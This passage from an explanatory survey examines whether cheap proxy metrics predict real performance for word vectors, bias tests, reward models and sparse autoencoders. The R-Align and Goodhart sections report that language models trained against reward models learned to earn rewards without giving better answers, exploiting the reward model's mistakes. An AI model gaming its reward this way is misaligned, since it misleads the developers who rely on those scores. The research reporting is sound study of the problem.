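The Spearman correlation with the intrinsic average, calculated from the table, is 0.94 for film reviews and 0.06 for noun phrases. Judging a review depends mostly on what its words mean, which the intrinsic tests also measure, while finding noun phrases depends more on grammar. The noun-phrase scores also leave little to predict, because they differ by only 0.22 points and a program without word vectors scored 93.78.

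The film-review result shows that a proxy can rank candidates correctly even when none of them is worth using. A simple program that counted the words in each review scored 88.90, far above all six sets of vectors.

#### One setting that reversed the ranking

In *Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vectors Fails to Predict Extrinsic Performance*, Chiu, Korhonen and Pyysalo (2016) varied only the window, the number of neighboring words that the algorithm counts as a word's context. They made nine sets of vectors, with windows from 1 to 30 words, and used them to label parts of speech and to find phrases and names. The table gives Spearman correlations for four of their eight collections of rated word pairs.

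| Word pairs | Phrases | Names | Parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353 | −0.90 | −0.75 | −0.88 |
| MEN | −0.98 | −0.83 | −0.97 |
| MTurk-771 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| SimLex-999 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

Six of the eight collections correlated negatively with all three tasks, so a developer would have done better to pick a set of vectors at random than to choose one using any of those six.

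The likely reason is that people give high ratings to related words as well as similar ones. In MEN, "rain" and "storm" score high, as do "stair" and "staircase". A wide window captures a word's topic, which helps match such ratings, while a narrow one captures its grammatical role, which helps with labeling. SimLex-999, which gives high ratings only to similar words, was the only collection that favored the narrowest window.

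The near-perfect correlations for SimLex-999 are weaker evidence than they look. The nine sets of word vectors differ only in window size, and both SimLex-999 and the task scores mostly fall as the window widens. Any other quantity that falls steadily with window size would correlate with the task scores about as well.

A study with more varied vectors did not reproduce the result. Tsvetkov, Faruqui and Dyer (2016), in *Correlation-based Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vector Representations*, compared 21 sets of word vectors from several algorithms and found that SimLex-999 scores correlated at only 0.20 with performance on part-of-speech labeling.

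#### A metric that did better

Tsvetkov and colleagues also proposed QVEC-CCA, a metric that compares word vectors with properties linguists recorded for each word. In their data, "duck" is an animal 31 percent of the time and a verb of motion 69 percent of the time. The metric finds the weighted sum of a vector's entries and the weighted sum of the properties that correlate most strongly with each other across thousands of words. The table gives the Pearson correlations of QVEC-CCA and of similarity ratings with performance on three tasks that depend on meaning.

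| Task | QVEC-CCA | MEN | SimLex-999 | WordSim-353 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging sentiment | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Sorting newsgroup posts | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Detecting metaphors | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.25 |

With 21 sets of vectors, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 0.93 correlation is about 0.83 to 0.97, so this is a real success, although some of the sets are variants of each other. To test grammar, Tsvetkov and colleagues replaced the meanings with parts of speech. The metric's correlation was then 0.50 with parsing (working out a sentence's grammatical structure) but only 0.23 with part-of-speech labeling, even though the metric used the same labels being predicted.

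Similarity ratings have also predicted downstream performance in some comparisons. *Evaluating Word Embedding Models* (2019) tested sixteen sets of vectors and recommended WordSim-353 and SimLex-999 as general predictors, although the sixteen sets were only eight originals and an adjusted version of each. For the six sets it trained on the same text, WordSim-353 scores have a Spearman correlation of 0.89 with how well a translation system predicted text.

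### Bias in word vectors and in applications

Word vectors also pick up stereotypes from text, and many researchers tried to remove them. They usually measured their progress on the vectors alone with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). For a job such as "physician", it computes

association = average cosine with male words − average cosine with female words

The WEAT score is the average association for one list of words, such as stereotypically male jobs, minus the average for another, with the difference divided by the standard deviation over both lists. A score of zero means the two averages are equal.

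In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether changing this score changes the behavior of programs that use the vectors. They raised and lowered the bias by removing selected sentences from the training text and by moving finished vectors closer together or farther apart. They then trained programs to detect hate speech in English and Spanish, and others to work out whom an English pronoun refers to. A biased pronoun program makes more mistakes when "she" refers to a farmer than when "he" does.

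They found no correlation that held across tasks, languages and algorithms. The clearest positive result was a moderate correlation for the pronoun task with word2vec vectors, but it disappeared with another algorithm, fastText. For English hate speech, the correlation with one measure of bias was positive when they adjusted the vectors after training and negative when they changed the training text, so the two canceled out in the combined data.

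Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the metric and the tasks had measured different biases. For example, one standard WEAT word list covers mathematics and the arts, while the pronoun test is about jobs. They made 45 sets of vectors with different levels of bias and took the WEAT words from each task's data. The table shows the range of Spearman correlations across both algorithms and several bias measures.

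| Word lists | Pronouns | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Standard WEAT lists | −0.22 to 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Lists taken from the task | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.23 to 0.33 |

Matching the words made WEAT a good predictor for pronouns but not for hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest that the pronoun program links a job to "he" or "she", which is close to what WEAT measures, whereas a hateful word doesn't always make a message hateful.

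Part of the improvement may come from how the researchers changed the vectors. When they switched to word lists from the task, they also used expanded versions of those lists to raise and lower the bias. The high correlations therefore show that WEAT can track a deliberate change to those words' vectors, but they may not hold for differences that arise naturally. The program was also still biased when the WEAT score was zero, with a gap of about 0.1 in F1 between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

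### Reward models and accuracy on preferences

A reward model is a network that gives a score to a language model's answer. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. If the two answers get scores r₁ and r₂, the model's probability that a person prefers the first is

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

A lead of one point therefore means a probability of 0.73. Developers use the scores in two ways. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and a program keeps the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that its answers score higher, commonly with the PPO algorithm.

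The intrinsic metric for a reward model is accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it scores the better answer higher. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that higher accuracy correlated with better language models, but that reward models with similar accuracy could give quite different results. The correlation was stronger for best-of-N than for PPO. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among the top reward models, scores on RewardBench, then the standard benchmark, correlated negatively with the results of reinforcement learning.

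#### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains one way that accuracy can fail. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also needs the scores to differ enough. If all the answers the language model is likely to give get nearly the same score, training does little to favor any of them.

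Suppose a language model gives four answers with almost equal probability and almost never gives a fifth, which is nonsense. Reward scores can range from −1 to 1, and both reward models below score the nonsense answer −1.

| | Best answer | Second | Third | Fourth | Pairs of likely answers in the right order | Variance over likely answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 6 of 6 | 0.000125 |
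| Reward model B | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 5 of 6 | 0.14 |

A is perfectly accurate, but it uses most of its range to separate the nonsense from everything else. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to improve the language model by a given amount is at least proportional to

variance^(−1/3)

The variance here is an average over the training prompts. B's variance is 1,120 times A's, so the minimum time is about ten times as long with A as with B (the cube root of 1,120 is 10.4). This is only a lower limit, so B could still be slow. The variance also depends on which answers the language model tends to give, so a reward model that works well for one language model can work badly for another.

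They tested this with a language model of 2.8 billion parameters and treated another reward model's scores as the true quality of its answers. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the language model's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. They made a sixth by shrinking the differences between the true scores while keeping their order.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on own answers | Accuracy on dataset answers |
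|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own answers | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| True order, small differences | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true quality had a Spearman correlation of 0.71 with reward variance, 0.20 with accuracy on the language model's own answers, and −0.54 with accuracy on the dataset's answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.83.

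The poor result for accuracy on the model's own answers comes largely from the artificial sixth model. Variance and this accuracy rank the other five models in the same order, so they predict those models' results equally well. The published correlations imply a correlation of 0.6 for both metrics when the sixth model is left out. The experiment therefore shows that accuracy can fail, but not that variance is the better metric for ordinary reward models. Razin and colleagues note that the relationship depends on which reward models a study includes.

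Variance alone is not enough either. In another of their experiments, training with the highest-variance public reward model increased that model's scores the most, but the model was inaccurate and true quality did not rise accordingly.

#### A benchmark that predicts one use and not the other

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested both uses of a reward model. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts on subjects such as mathematics, safety and factual accuracy. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct answer from four, so random guessing scores 25 percent. Testing a reward model with 8 billion parameters on the benchmark takes about eight minutes, while each of the paper's PPO runs took two days on 16 GPUs.

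For best-of-N, they had a language model write 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests and let 113 reward models choose among them. The average score of the chosen answers had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' benchmark scores. Scores on the mathematics part of the benchmark predicted results in mathematics and coding especially well. *RM-Bench* (2024) had also found that reward models with higher benchmark scores gave larger best-of-N gains in these two subjects.

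They then used 17 of the reward models for PPO. Nine were reasonably good and came from the same family as the language model, with training prompts like those used in PPO. Three were deliberately bad, trained on data with the preferences reversed. The other five were good but mismatched, because they either came from a different model (Llama 8B Instruct) or had different training prompts. The table gives the Pearson correlations between benchmark scores and results, calculated from Malik and colleagues' published scores.

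| Reward models included | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Without the three bad ones | 0.66 | −0.72 |
| Only the nine good, matched ones | 0.72 | −0.26 |

Three bad reward models are enough to turn a strong negative correlation for PPO (−0.72) into an equally strong positive one. The negative correlation comes from the mismatched reward models, which have high benchmark scores but give worse results. The one with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, was also the best for choosing among 16 answers, but the language model trained with it scored only 54.5 on nine tests, up from 54.1 before training.

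The −0.26 in the last row means very little, because the nine matched reward models scored between 49.8 and 68.7 on the benchmark but all produced language models that scored between 59.5 and 60.7. A developer could have used the benchmark to avoid the three bad reward models, but not to choose among these nine. Even for best-of-16, the correlation drops from 0.72 to about 0.35 without the weakest of the nine.

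Malik and colleagues advise that developers who plan to use PPO should apply the method behind a high-scoring reward model to their own language model, instead of downloading that reward model.

#### Attempts to improve the metric in 2026

Newer reward models that write out their reasoning before they judge have the same problem. *R-Align* (2026) compared two such models with similar scores on three benchmarks, and used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter language model. The rewards rose steadily in both cases. With one reward model, the language model kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and following instructions, but with the other its average score collapsed, so it had clearly learned to earn rewards without giving better answers.

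*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) tries to improve on accuracy by weighting some ranking errors more heavily than others, since some do no harm in reinforcement learning and a few even help. Across three families of language models, the weighted metric usually predicted the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

Another approach changes the test data. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can judge answers by an individual user's preferences. It reports that its scores correlate with both best-of-N and PPO results much more strongly than other benchmarks' scores do. Personalization is narrower than general quality, so this result may not carry over to other uses.

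### Sparse autoencoders, sparsity and reconstruction error

A sparse autoencoder is a network that researchers use to study what happens inside a language model. At each step of its computation, a language model represents the text as a long vector of numbers that are hard to interpret one by one. The autoencoder rewrites this vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Researchers hope each direction, called a feature, stands for something a person can understand, such as text in French.

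Two standard metrics for sparse autoencoders are quick to compute. Sparsity is measured by the average number of features in use at once, where fewer is better. Reconstruction error is the difference between the original vector and the sum of the features. The two conflict because using more features makes the vector easier to rebuild. Autoencoders are trained to keep both low.

An autoencoder can do well on both metrics and still have misleading features. Suppose a language model adds the direction (1, 0) whenever a text is about an animal, and also adds (0, 1) if the animal is a dog. A text about a cat gives the vector (1, 0), and one about a dog gives (1, 1). Here are two autoencoders for 100 texts about animals, 30 of them about dogs:

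| Autoencoder's features | Features used for a dog | Average features per text | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 | 1.3 | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

The autoencoder in the second row is sparser and has no more error, so it scores better on the standard metrics. But a researcher who uses its (1, 0) feature to find texts about animals will miss every text about dogs.

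Tests on real language models also suggest that choosing an autoencoder by standard metrics alone, such as reconstruction error, can lead to the wrong design. *SAEBench* (2025) compared several kinds of autoencoder on a wider set of tests. Matryoshka autoencoders, which arrange features in a hierarchy, reconstructed their input slightly less accurately than other designs but were far better at keeping different concepts in separate features.

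The wider tests are closer to what researchers want, but they are still proxies. One, sparse probing, checks whether a few features are enough to detect a known concept. Another has a language model describe a feature and checks whether the description predicts when the feature is active. Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers can't check directly whether an autoencoder that passes these tests has found them.

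*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) avoids this problem by using an artificial model with about 16,000 features that the researchers chose. They train autoencoders on it, measure how well each one recovers the known features, and check whether scores on SAEBench's tests correlate with that recovery. The paper points out that the field progresses through small comparisons, such as between two penalties for using many features. A noisy test could therefore lead researchers to adopt changes that don't help and miss ones that do. But the artificial model's activity is designed to be a sum of a few features, and a real language model's may not be, so a test that passes this check could still fail in practice.

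### What separates the successes from the failures

The proxies worked best when the final system used the component in nearly the same way as the metric did. Best-of-N keeps the answer that the reward model scores highest, and accuracy measures how often that answer is right. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-N. In reinforcement learning, many rounds of training come between the scores and the result, and a perfectly accurate reward model can do badly. Tokenizer metrics resemble the reinforcement learning case, because a tokenizer affects a model's quality only through the full course of training. The exception is the cost of running a model, which a developer can calculate directly from the compression rate.

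Optimizing a proxy makes it less reliable, as Goodhart's law predicts. Sparse autoencoders are the most exposed because their training lowers the same two numbers that researchers then use to compare them. BPE similarly lowers the token count used to compare tokenizers. With reward models, the problem comes from training the language model to produce high-scoring answers, which tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes. This doesn't happen with a tokenizer, because it stays fixed while the language model trains. A proxy can also fail without being optimized. Chiu and colleagues did not tune their word vectors to match the similarity ratings, yet most of the correlations with downstream performance were negative.

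The range of candidates mattered as much for reward models as it did in Goldman and colleagues' study of tokenizers, where most of the correlation for classification tasks came from the two worst tokenizers. But range does not explain every success. In Schnabel and colleagues' results for film reviews, the correlation is still 0.80 without the two worst methods, although only four methods remain.

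As with tokenizers, a metric for any of these three components can predict performance on one task and fail on another. Matching the metric to the task helped with pronouns and judging sentiment, but not with part-of-speech labeling. Similarly, Meister designed digit-boundary F1, a tokenizer metric, with arithmetic in mind, but it penalizes the single-digit tokens that did best in small experiments.
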